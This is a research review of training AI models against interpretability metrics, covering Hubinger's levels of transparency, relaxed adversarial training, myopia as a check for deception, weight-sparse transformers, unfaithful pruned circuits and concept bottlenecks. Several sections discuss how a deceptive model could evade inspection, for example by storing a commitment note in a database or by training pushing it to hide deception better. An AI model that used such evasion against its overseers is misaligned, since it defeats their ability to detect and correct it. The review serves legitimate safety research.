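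The right-hand column matters most for training transparency. At level 3, a developer can train a part of a model until the tool indicates that it has some property, and for most properties the part will really have it. Hubinger described progress on this in 2022 as "essentially nonexistent". Even complete success would let developers enforce only claims about parts of a model.

At level 6, developers could reliably keep a whole kind of computation out of a model, as long as the model never becomes deceptive. Hubinger regards this as the tipping point at which it becomes feasible to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Developers would still have to know which computations to forbid. One reader thought researchers could probably reach level 6 quickly for small image classifiers trained on simple datasets, but saw no reason to be confident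 that the methods would also work for language models.

At level 8, developers could take a deceptive model and train the deception away. Hubinger calls this the "holy grail" but doesn't think safety requires it.

The bottom row also creates a problem for the middle one. If a tool works only on models that aren't deceptive, a developer who can't tell whether a model is deceptive doesn't know whether to trust the tool's readings. Levels 4 and 5 don't solve this problem, but Level 6 may, because a developer who can safely train on the readings can use them to keep a model from developing something that deception requires.

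### Following each update

Training might make the metric unreliable, so Hubinger proposes understanding the changes gradient descent makes as it makes them. If researchers know why an update changed a weight, they can see whether it made the model more readable or exploited a flaw in the tool. This is why Hubinger expected level 3 to require level 2.

In the two-layer linear network described earlier, for example, the swap that hides a computation from a fixed tool also forces a matching change in the second matrix. Someone who follows both matrices sees that the network still uses the computation.

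The commenter who preferred "partial" and "comprehensive" expected that understanding how training works would help little here. They thought that inspecting finished models might help somewhat, but that tools that stay reliable when models are trained on them need a fundamentally different approach. Such an approach might reliably connect a network's internal data structures to the things they represent in the world, or find mathematical definitions of goals, search and world models that hold for any dangerous kind of goal-seeking. The commenter also doubted that training on such tools was a good strategy.

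I think the commenter is partly right. To judge whether an update actually improved readability, a reviewer needs a better standard of readability than the metric, and getting such a standard is most of the problem. But comparing a network before and after a small change may be easier than judging it from scratch. In the matrix example, the reviewer only has to notice that the same computation has moved, which doesn't require a general definition of readability.

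Scale is the other difficulty. Even a modest training run has tens of thousands of updates, and each may change a billion weights by tiny amounts. A disguise could build up over thousands of updates, none of which looks suspicious. Software would have to review the updates, and if its results determined which ones to keep, training would start to select for updates that pass. This would still put pressure on the model, though less than a term in the loss would, because gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

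Four years after Hubinger's post, this kind of understanding was still rare. In *Position*, a paper calling for a science of training dynamics, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on circuits describes which computations a model performs without explaining why they developed. Most such studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. Biderman and colleagues list three increasingly difficult abilities: predicting how a training run will turn out, redirecting it while it is under way, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a chosen property. Hubinger's remedy requires at least the ability to redirect training, at the level of individual updates.

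### The copying-heads experiment

Hubinger also thought that researchers could learn a lot by training on existing transparency metrics and studying what goes wrong. One suggestion concerns attention heads, the units of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some are copying heads, which make the model more likely to output a token (a word or piece of a word) when they attend to it.

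*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a test for them. Multiplying the head's weights by the model's input and output weights gives a matrix, $W_E W_{OV} W_U$, with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the amount by which attending to token $i$ raises the score of token $j$. A copying head has large positive numbers on the diagonal, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ tend to be positive. A common summary is

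$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which equals 1 if every non-zero eigenvalue is positive. In small models made only of attention layers, this number agreed well with the copying that researchers observed directly, according to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

Hubinger proposed training a small model so that all its heads count as copying heads by this metric, and then studying what it learned. The model might learn to perform its task by copying alone, or it might perform other operations in ways that the metric doesn't detect.

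It is easy to construct a head of the second kind on paper. Take a vocabulary of "one", "two" and "three", in that order, and a head with the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When this head attends to "one", it raises the score of "one" by 0.1 and the score of "two" by 5, so it counts upwards. But the metric gives it a perfect score for copying, because the eigenvalues of a triangular matrix are its diagonal entries, which here are all 0.1. These small entries hardly affect the output, so they add almost nothing to the task loss. Real language models contain similar "successor heads", which promote the next number or weekday. In a model that also has other kinds of layers, the non-copying computation could move there. The experiment would show whether gradient descent finds such solutions in practice.

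Nobody appears to have published a run of it. The closest work is *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), in which Şahin, Feucht and colleagues changed how much a model gains from copying. They trained two billion-parameter language models on the same text. For one, they left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by finding an earlier occurrence of the preceding token and copying what came next. This removed 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens 93.7% of the time and the altered one 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens left out at random, scored 93.5%.

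They also scored each head on whether it attends to the token to be copied. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80% at some point in training, and in the altered model only one did. But a head that attends to a token doesn't necessarily copy it. Of the ten highest-scoring heads in the altered model, six lowered the score of the correct token, compared with two of the top ten in the ordinary model. This is useful under the altered loss because, wherever a token has occurred before and the next position still counts towards the loss, the continuation that a head could copy is wrong, so it helps to find that continuation and rule it out.

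Şahin and colleagues' result shows that a reliable sign of copying in ordinary models can become a poor one when the training objective changes. They didn't train on the attention score, so this isn't an example of training exploiting a metric. The eigenvalue metric was also checked on ordinary models, and nobody knows how well that agreement would hold in Hubinger's experiment.

Hubinger considered it a good early goal for level 3 to use a transparency metric in training to remove something that otherwise appears in every model. The study also comes close to this goal. The altered model didn't go through the usual sudden change in which copying appears, but the researchers achieved this by choosing which tokens counted, with no transparency metric in the loss.

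### Is gradient descent the easier adversary?

Tools at level 6 must withstand gradient descent, and those at level 7 must withstand a deceptive model. Like Xu, Hubinger thinks gradient descent is easier to withstand, because it takes small, local steps while a deceptive model can plan.

Hubinger adds that such a model could evade inspection without knowing about its own weights. For example, it could save a note in a database it can consult, committing itself to behave well until something very strange happens, and then stop thinking about it. An inspector reading its activations in the meantime would find no plotting. Hubinger compares this to people trying to trick a lie detector, and guesses that they could learn to fool any detector neuroscientists could build at the time, possibly just by reasoning about how it works. The comparison is imperfect because researchers have better access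 to a model's neurons than to a person's, but a model may have more control over its own thoughts.

Hubinger also gives two reasons for the opposite view. Gradient descent has direct access to the weights, as mentioned earlier, and it has much more computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much compute as processing it in normal use, so a model trained on ten trillion tokens would have to process thirty trillion to use as much compute as its training did.

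Small steps help only if developers can understand them, which Hubinger acknowledges by making the argument from small steps depend on level 5. Without tools at that level, a simple process can still defeat a simple metric, as the example of the matrix that counts upwards suggests. The note in the database works only if the model has somewhere to keep it, and a developer can read or remove the database.

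If a developer trains a deceptive model on a tool's output, the tool faces both adversaries at once, gradient descent and the model. Hubinger has pointed out that if such a model is hiding its deception badly, the quickest way for training to improve the tool's reading may be to make the model hide it better. Level 8 therefore can't be easier than level 6, because its tools face everything that the tools at level 6 face and a deceptive model as well. Whether level 7 is harder than level 6 is less clear, and probably depends on the tool and on how capable the model is.

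### Only the models that training reaches

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger argues that a safety check only has to work on the models that training could pass through, not on every possible model.

Ordinary adversarial training uses a second system, the adversary, to search for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and then penalises the model for them. It fails if nobody can construct the input. The relaxed version, which Paul Christiano proposed, asks the adversary only for a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to behave unacceptably on inputs of that kind. In Hubinger's version the penalty is roughly

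$$\max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha) \cdot P(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is a description and $P(\alpha)$ is the probability that a matching input turns up once the model is in use.

The overseer can't run the model on such inputs, so it has to estimate the second probability by looking inside the model. Hubinger wants the overseer to be uncertain by default and to become confident only if the model is transparent enough that any problem would be visible. An opaque model then incurs a penalty even if it is harmless, so training favors readable models. Hubinger thinks the hardest condition to meet is that there must be a model that is both capable and transparent enough to convince the overseer, and that training can find without too much difficulty.

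The overseer in this scheme is people working with the model's help, so if the model becomes deceptive, the overseer may be compromised too. Hubinger proposes using an older version of the model that the developers still trust. Suppose a model needs at least 1,000 training steps to go from acceptable to able to fool that older version. The developers check the model before the 1,000 steps are up. If they find a problem, they test the saved copy from halfway through and keep halving the remaining interval until, after about ten tests, they know the step at which the problem began. They then go back to just before that step and change the training.

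Hubinger later defended this idea against a critic of transparency tools. The critic argued that a tool must simplify a model to be useful, so a deceptive model can hide what matters in the details the tool leaves out. For example, an image classifier might learn to check whether it is night and use this check to detect that training is over, while the tool omits the check as a minor detail. The critic also argued that if the tool were good enough to avoid such mistakes, developers might as well train a deception detector directly. Hubinger agreed that there is little hope once a model is fully deceptive and trying to fool the tools, but said that their purpose is to stop training from producing such a model. The critic thought it might still be possible to detect deception in an arbitrary model unless it were much smarter than the overseer, but accepted that monitoring the model throughout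 training would greatly improve the guarantee against deception.

A third participant pointed out that this depends on deception developing slowly enough for someone to catch it on the way. Copying is a much simpler ability, but it offers a partial comparison. In Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model, strong copying heads appeared suddenly, while in the altered model the one strong head took 1,800 steps to form. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses the appearance of copying heads as a phase transition, like the freezing of water, and examines how its type depends on the form of attention. How abrupt a change is thus seems to depend on the objective and possibly on the architecture. Biderman and colleagues, citing other research, report that a smooth loss curve can hide abrupt gains in individual skills, so the overall loss may give no warning. Frequent checks can catch even an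 abrupt change, provided that it takes more than one update and the tools can detect it.

Early success at catching deception can also be misleading. Hubinger warned that a weak model's first attempts may be clumsy and easy to catch, which gives the impression that there will always be a warning. A more capable model may hide its deception as soon as it becomes deceptive.

Adding the metric to the loss changes which models training reaches, so a tool that is accurate on the models in an ordinary run may fail on the new ones. The metric must therefore stay accurate when it is trained against, even if it only has to work on models that training reaches. When a reader raised a similar worry, Hubinger replied that before the model is deceptive, this is an ordinary overfitting problem and probably solvable.

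### Checking for what deception needs

Hubinger proposes precursor checking as a way to get from level 6 to protection against deception. Developers look for something a model must have before it can become deceptive, and train it away while the model is not yet trying to evade the tools.

The usual candidate is long-term planning. A model that behaves well now in order to pursue its own goals after training has to give weight to later outcomes. *Open Problems with Myopia* defines one kind of "myopic" agent as having a time discount rate of zero, so it gives no weight to future rewards. Such a model has no reason to give up reward now for reward later. Hubinger suggests that developers may find it easier to guarantee that a model plans only a short way ahead than to look for deception itself.

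This works only if every deceptive model has the precursor. Otherwise, a deceptive model can pass the check. For example, short planning may not rule out deception. Hubinger notes that a model that plans only a short way ahead might cooperate with later versions of itself, and together they could act like a model with long-term plans.

*Deep Deceptiveness* raises a more general difficulty. Suppose developers train a model against every hint of deceptiveness while its general reasoning improves. If deceiving them would serve its goals, the model may still come to do so by combining general problem-solving skills, none of which looks deceptive in isolation. The only precursor to the deception might then be general reasoning ability, which developers can't remove without making the model useless.

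Less drastic restrictions also exclude useful models. A developer who wants a model to run a month-long project can't easily forbid it to plan a month ahead. A narrower condition excludes fewer useful models, but it rules out deception less safely and leaves less time between the first warning and a deceptive model.

*Monitoring for deceptive alignment* proposes using the precursors of deception to compare different ways of building AI. If researchers can't safely demonstrate deception itself, they can demonstrate its precursors and measure how often each method produces them, and developers could then choose a safer method. A precursor that often accompanies deception would be informative even if deception could occur without it. Because this use doesn't involve training on the precursor, it would remain a held-out check.

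## Does training with sparse weights expose the algorithm?

Anyone can count the non-zero weights in a network, so training can't produce a false count. A network with fewer connections also has fewer paths for a reader to follow, so this count is an obvious candidate for a readability metric. But such a network may not be easier to understand. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether it is in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and held almost all of the weights at zero.

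### Training with few connections

The layers of a transformer read from and write to a shared list of numbers, whose positions are called channels. Most of the models in this study had 2,048 channels. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every neuron reads from and writes to every channel, so the network can easily spread one concept over many neurons. If each neuron can use only a handful of channels, spreading a concept out leaves fewer connections for other things.

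Gao and colleagues impose this limit after each training step updates the weights. They keep the largest entries in each weight matrix, ignoring the sign, and set the rest to zero. For example, a rule that keeps half of the weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05 would leave 0.9 and −0.4. The next step still updates the zeroed weights, so a connection can come back if its update is large enough to displace another. Over the first half of training, the share of weights allowed to be nonzero shrinks from 100% to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. The researchers also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

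A penalty on the number of non-zero weights would be closer to the training objective described earlier, but this number, like the path length in tree regularisation, gives gradient descent no usable slope. The team tried a known method of smoothing it, but the resulting models predicted text slightly worse at every level of sparsity. Under a strong penalty, they also tended to lose all their non-zero weights and stop learning. With the hard limit, the loss contains no term for readability, so it does not directly reward the model for disguising anything.

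### Cutting out a circuit

To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. One task is to close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow its name.

For each task, a pruning algorithm looks for the smallest part of the model that can still do it. It treats the model as nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a shared channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. Every node $i$ gets a switch $m_i$, which is 1 if the node stays on and 0 if it goes off. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data, whatever the input. The algorithm searches for the switches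 that minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}(m) + k \sum_i m_i,$$

where $k$ is the price of keeping a node. The model's weights stay as they are. The result is the smallest circuit the search can find with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The team then counts the circuit's edges and averages over the tasks.

Circuits from sparse models had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits from dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuits were also necessary, because the model did badly at the task when the researchers fixed only the circuit's nodes at their average values.

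Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of non-zero weights gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. A wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for them. However, the team found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Training on more text also improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

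A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little from scattered zeros. The team thinks such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the computing requirement "terrible" and says having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts to get clean circuits.

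One way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. The researchers trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into the dense model's and back. They then changed the channel that stores the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The researchers call these results preliminary.

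### Two circuits read by hand

The researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Suppose the code so far is `print("hello`. In the first layer, two neurons respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects quotes, because its activation is positive for either kind of mark. The other stores the type, because its activation is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

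An attention head in a later layer completes the algorithm. It compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions that match best. The key comes from the quote detector, so the head attends to the opening mark. The value comes from the neuron that stores the quote type. If the value is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single one.

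This circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that the two neurons and the head's key and value channels have. The other 32 connect the same parts to the rest of the network. When the researchers looked at the circuit's nodes across all the training data, some had the same meaning everywhere and others didn't. The explanation therefore covers only what these parts do in this task.

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. Each opening bracket switches on a detector. An attention head that attends almost equally to every token then averages the detector's output over the text so far, and the model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model outputs two brackets if the average is higher.

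An average is a poor way to count, because it falls as the text gets longer. Take a nested list with two opening brackets and a flat list with one, each ten tokens long. The averages are 0.2 and 0.1, and a threshold of 0.15 separates them. At 14 tokens the nested list's average is only

$$2/14 \approx 0.143,$$

and the model should close it as if it were flat. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Gao and colleagues derived this prediction from the circuit and tested it on the full model, with nothing switched off. The model did fail on long nested lists, and the failures tracked the activation that carries the average. The team also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in a comment would raise the average and make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and this worked too.

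This is better evidence than a low loss on the original task, because the new inputs differed from those used to find the circuit and could have shown the explanation to be wrong. Long lists also fooled dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may count in the same way, though two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. The published account of the bracket circuit is less complete than that of the string circuit. The researchers merged some redundant nodes by hand and left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

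Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy" for interpretability and say that fixing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. Under a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, the model should still do the task when a tester gives an irrelevant node any activation it has on ordinary text. Their circuits don't fully meet that standard. They argue that the weaker test loses little, because putting a network into an unusual state should harm performance much more often than help it. This argument is reasonable for a state picked at random, but the pruning algorithm searches for states that help.

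### Pruning can find rules the model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), Drori repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. The main result mostly held up. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, two of the three sparse models did, by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, and Drori then tested whether they matched what the models were doing.

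In one test, Drori replaced the correct answers in a pronoun task with nonsensical ones. The model normally completes "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" and the same sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. No model had learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense rule was only slightly harder to find. Drori also cites earlier studies in which similar methods found working parts in image networks with random weights.

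A plausible explanation is that a large network contains weak links from names to many different words. Stronger signals outweigh these links in the full model, but pruning removes those signals and keeps the links needed for the task. Drori found that LayerNorm, the rescaling step that let hidden features back into the SoLU models, contributes to this. Switching nodes off makes the activations smaller overall, and LayerNorm then amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes can have the effect of many. When Drori made the pruned model use the full model's scaling factors, circuits with the same loss were much larger.

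Other tests compared individual parts before and after pruning. In one circuit, a node was negative for female names and close to zero otherwise, but in the full model the same node was positive for male names. Another node detected questions after pruning but not before. One attention head attended back to the name in the full model but equally to everything in the pruned model. The pruned circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond to names.

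The most telling test checked the circuits on new inputs. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the pronoun should match the first name. Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these sentences, matching the first name's gender gives the same pronoun as choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. The two rules differ when both names have the same gender. For "when rita went to the shop, mia urged", the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him".

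The full model gave the correct pronoun 81% of the time on the new sentences, so it can't have been relying on the rule about the second name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. In many of those 77, the circuit was wrong on almost all the new sentences, which means it used that rule. Someone who read only one of these circuits could describe it accurately and still be wrong about the model.

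Drori considers these results evidence against the pruning algorithm, but little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. They also don't directly show that OpenAI's circuits are unfaithful. Drori mostly switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this usually gave smaller circuits than using averages, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, even matching a pronoun to a name took about 100 nodes. OpenAI's bracket circuit also made correct predictions about the full model on new inputs, which many of Drori's circuits would have failed to do.

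This is a case of Goodhart's law caused by the pruning search, not by training. The search optimises circuit size and task loss, and it can improve both by selecting a circuit whose computation differs from the one it is supposed to reveal.

### Ablating the worst combination

A commenter on Drori's post had seen the same problem elsewhere and proposed a remedy. With enough nodes to choose from, a search can find a set of important nodes whose effects cancel, so the model still gives the right answer when they are all switched off. Suppose that one node outside the circuit adds 3 to the score of the right answer and another subtracts 3. Switching both off leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, even though switching off either one alone would change the score by 3.

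The commenter therefore suggested letting an adversary choose which of the remaining nodes to switch off. If $C$ is the set of nodes in the circuit, ordinary pruning requires a low loss with every node outside $C$ off. The stricter test requires

$$\max_{S \,\subseteq\, \text{nodes outside } C} L_{\text{task}}(S \text{ off}) \le 0.15.$$

The circuit for the nonsense task fails this test immediately, because the adversary can leave every node on and the full model doesn't follow the nonsense rule. The rule about the second name is harder to exclude, because the full model also gives the right answers on the sentences used for pruning. The adversary has to leave only some of the nodes on and find a combination that makes the circuit fail.

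Just 20 nodes outside the circuit give over a million combinations, so in practice the adversary has to search by gradient ascent, which may miss the worst one. The adversary also needs some restrictions, because if it can choose a different combination for every input, it can exploit random noise and break faithful circuits too. The commenter's team makes it use the same combination for a whole batch of inputs.

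Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use adversarial ablation on an ordinary dense model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple components that add up to the original weights. They optimise the split so that only a few components matter for any given input and the output survives the worst combination of full and partial ablations of the others. In a shorter post of the same title, they report that adversarial ablation seemed important for finding which components really contributed to an output. They think this casts doubt on the circuits that most other methods find. This procedure doesn't require a dense model, and Drori suggested repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models with a more faithful way of pruning. Stricter tests tend to require larger circuits, so the sixteenfold difference might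 shrink, but the dense models' circuits could grow just as much.

### When does a single weight matter?

Removing one weight at a time, while leaving the rest of the model intact, also avoids the problems of pruning. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* with one of OpenAI's sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's study, and the ordinary small language model Pythia-70m.

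They set a weight to zero, run the model on ordinary text and record where its predictions change most. A language model looks at these places and writes up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, the researchers switch the weight back on only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose that removing the weight adds 0.0010 to the loss. If restoring it where the rule applies brings the extra loss down to 0.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else recovers only 10%, the rule has found the right places. The score is

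$$\min(\text{recovery},\ 1 - \text{recovery elsewhere}) = \min(0.9,\ 0.9) = 0.9.$$

A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. The limit on positions excludes rules that recover the effect by applying almost everywhere. The researchers then score the chosen rule on ten text samples that the rule-writing model didn't see, and count a weight only if the average score is reliably high.

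| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, and varied by up to about 30 points on a less strict version of the measure, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

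This evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on the pruning algorithm. Only one weight is missing at a time, so the search can't combine removals whose effects cancel out. However, if two weights do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, and the test will make both look unimportant. Most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models also have no reliable rule, but some may have a simple role that a short rule about nearby tokens can't express. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit matters while a string is still open. The best rule that used only the current token scored −0.98, and one that could look back eight tokens scored 0.83.

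The rules also describe when a weight matters, such as after `import`, but not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that developers could train a model to increase the share of weights with reliable rules. This would turn their measure into a transparency metric, which would need a held-out check.

### A known algorithm and an unfaithful circuit

All these studies have to judge circuits without knowing the model's true algorithm. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) avoids this by starting with a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer computes

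$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),$$
$$g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1, and the same goes for $c$, $d$ and the other two. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The algorithm therefore has two steps, and the second one uses the results of the first.

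The researchers then trained a transcoder, a separate network that imitates parts of a model using features that are mostly inactive. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to that layer and all later ones. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits in large language models. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the model's activations and penalises active features.

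The transcoder reproduced every activation perfectly, but it used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table. Four detected the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and the other four detected a pair that didn't differ. A circuit drawn from this transcoder would show the answer coming from the inputs in one step. But removing the second-layer neuron from the real network destroys the answer.

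The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it increases very little when an already active feature writes to another layer. In a common version of the penalty, a feature that writes to two layers with strength 1 each adds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while two separate features would add 2. Skipping the second step therefore gives a lower penalty than representing it. A transcoder trained separately for each layer can't take this shortcut, and in the experiment it represented both steps.

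An earlier toy example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, showed that transcoders can compute an absolute value by a different mechanism from the network they imitate. The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while single-layer transcoders did not. When the researchers studied how Gemma 2 recites a software licence, one tool suggested a memorised lookup and the other general grammar with a correction on top, and nobody knows which is right.

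One commenter said an unfaithful circuit mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and proposed testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than matching answers. The commenter's standard may be enough for safety in many cases, as it was for the long lists, provided someone can construct the inputs that matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes cross-layer transcoders as useful, but recommends checking their fidelity on the particular model and task before drawing strong conclusions.

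Penalizing the length of an explanation can make it omit a step that the model takes, as this experiment shows, even when the explanation reproduces the model's activations exactly. The experiment rewarded sparsity in the imitation and kept the network's own weights fixed, so it is not evidence that sparse training makes a model's own computation misleading.

### What circuit size measures

In a circuit with nine edges, nine connections are enough to reach a chosen loss on chosen inputs, with the rest of the network held in a chosen state. Drori's results show how much the inputs and the state of the other nodes matter. Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that the unit of counting also matters for image classifiers.

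Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from pretrained dense vision transformers and, in most cases, trained the models further to recover accuracy. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups. Zhang then looked for the circuit behind each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator". To make the comparison fair, Zhang limited the amplification by LayerNorm and compared circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well. The circuits in the pruned models contained about a third as many weights at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the models. They used slightly more nodes, on average between 15.6% and 15.9% of the total, compared with 15.0% in the dense model.

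OpenAI's main figure counts edges, so Zhang's result suggests that the figure may partly reflect sparse models simply having fewer edges. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse language models, although Drori's main comparison didn't limit LayerNorm.

The two kinds of model also became sparse in different ways. Zhang suggests that a network can organise its computation around sparse connections if it learns with few of them, but that removing weights after training leaves the old organisation in place. Training the same vision transformers with sparse weights from the start would test this. The circuits seem to contain weights that matter for their class. Zhang removed 70% of the models' weights and, without further training, restored the missing weights inside a class's own circuit. This undid 93% or 81% of the damage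 to that class, depending on how the weights had been chosen for removal. Restoring as many weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

However, developers may not need sparse training to get small circuits. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix $W$ of a finished dense model by a product $AB$ of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates new intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The resulting circuits had fewer edges than those from competing methods, including transcoders, when the replacements were equally accurate. The researchers applied the method to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model far larger than any of the weight-sparse ones, and to all the attention and neuron layers of the smallest GPT-2. They choose a circuit by ranking the units and keeping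 the top ones, which leaves less room to find combinations of units whose effects cancel. But they also fix the remaining units at their averages, and the circuits describe an approximation of the model, so here too a small circuit isn't necessarily faithful to the model.

Circuit size measures how little of a network is enough for a task. A smaller circuit gives a person less to examine, and the string and bracket circuits show that what remains can be simple enough to understand. But circuit size doesn't measure whether the model uses the circuit in the same way when the rest of the network is switched on.

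None of these experiments included circuit size in a model's training loss. If one did, training could reduce the measured circuit size by simplifying the model's computation. It could also produce small substitute circuits that work when the pruning algorithm switches off the rest of the model, while the full model still uses a more complicated computation. Adversarial ablation would make such substitutes harder to produce, but nobody has tested whether it would stay accurate when circuit size is part of the loss.

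## Can a model be trained to compute through named concepts or a given program?

OpenAI's researchers needed about a day to work out by hand what the parts of one sparse circuit meant. A developer can instead choose the meanings in advance and train the network to compute with them. These meanings can be named concepts or the steps of a program.

### Concept bottlenecks

The standard method comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part of the network, $g$, turns an input $x$, such as a knee X-ray, into a score for each concept on a list, such as "bone spurs". The second part, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone. Each training example needs labels $c$ for its concepts as well as the right answer $y$, and training minimises a sum of two losses:

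$$L_{\text{task}}\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}}\big(g(x),\, c\big).$$

The concept loss is low when the scores match their labels, so it serves as a transparency metric for which lower values are better.

In the simplest version, $f$ is a weighted sum. Suppose the score for severe arthritis is twice the score for "narrow joint space" plus the score for "bone spurs". For an X-ray with concept scores of 0.9 and 0.5, it is

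$$2 \times 0.9 + 1 \times 0.5 = 2.3.$$

Narrow joint space contributes 1.8 and bone spurs contribute 0.5. A doctor who sees no bone spurs can set that concept to zero, and the total falls to 1.8.

Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models were more accurate than standard ones on knee X-rays, so using named concepts doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. The method requires concept labels for the training data, and the list of concepts may leave out something needed for the task. In that case, developers can add a side channel from the input directly to the answer, but the concepts don't explain whatever passes through it.

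### What a concept score can carry besides its name

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes-or-no label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict the label "male". Suppose the score is 0.81 for young people in that team's shirt and 0.89 for other young people. Both scores count as yes, so the concept looks perfectly accurate, but the second part of the network can use the difference to predict "male". Researchers call this concept leakage, and it is easy to miss because it doesn't lower the model's accuracy.

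*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment that exposed it. The task was to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only two concepts, each of which marks a single digit, such as "is a 3" and "is a 4". The true labels identify those two digits and leave four odd and four even ones that look the same. If all digits are equally common, the best accuracy anyone can get from the labels is

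$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%.$$

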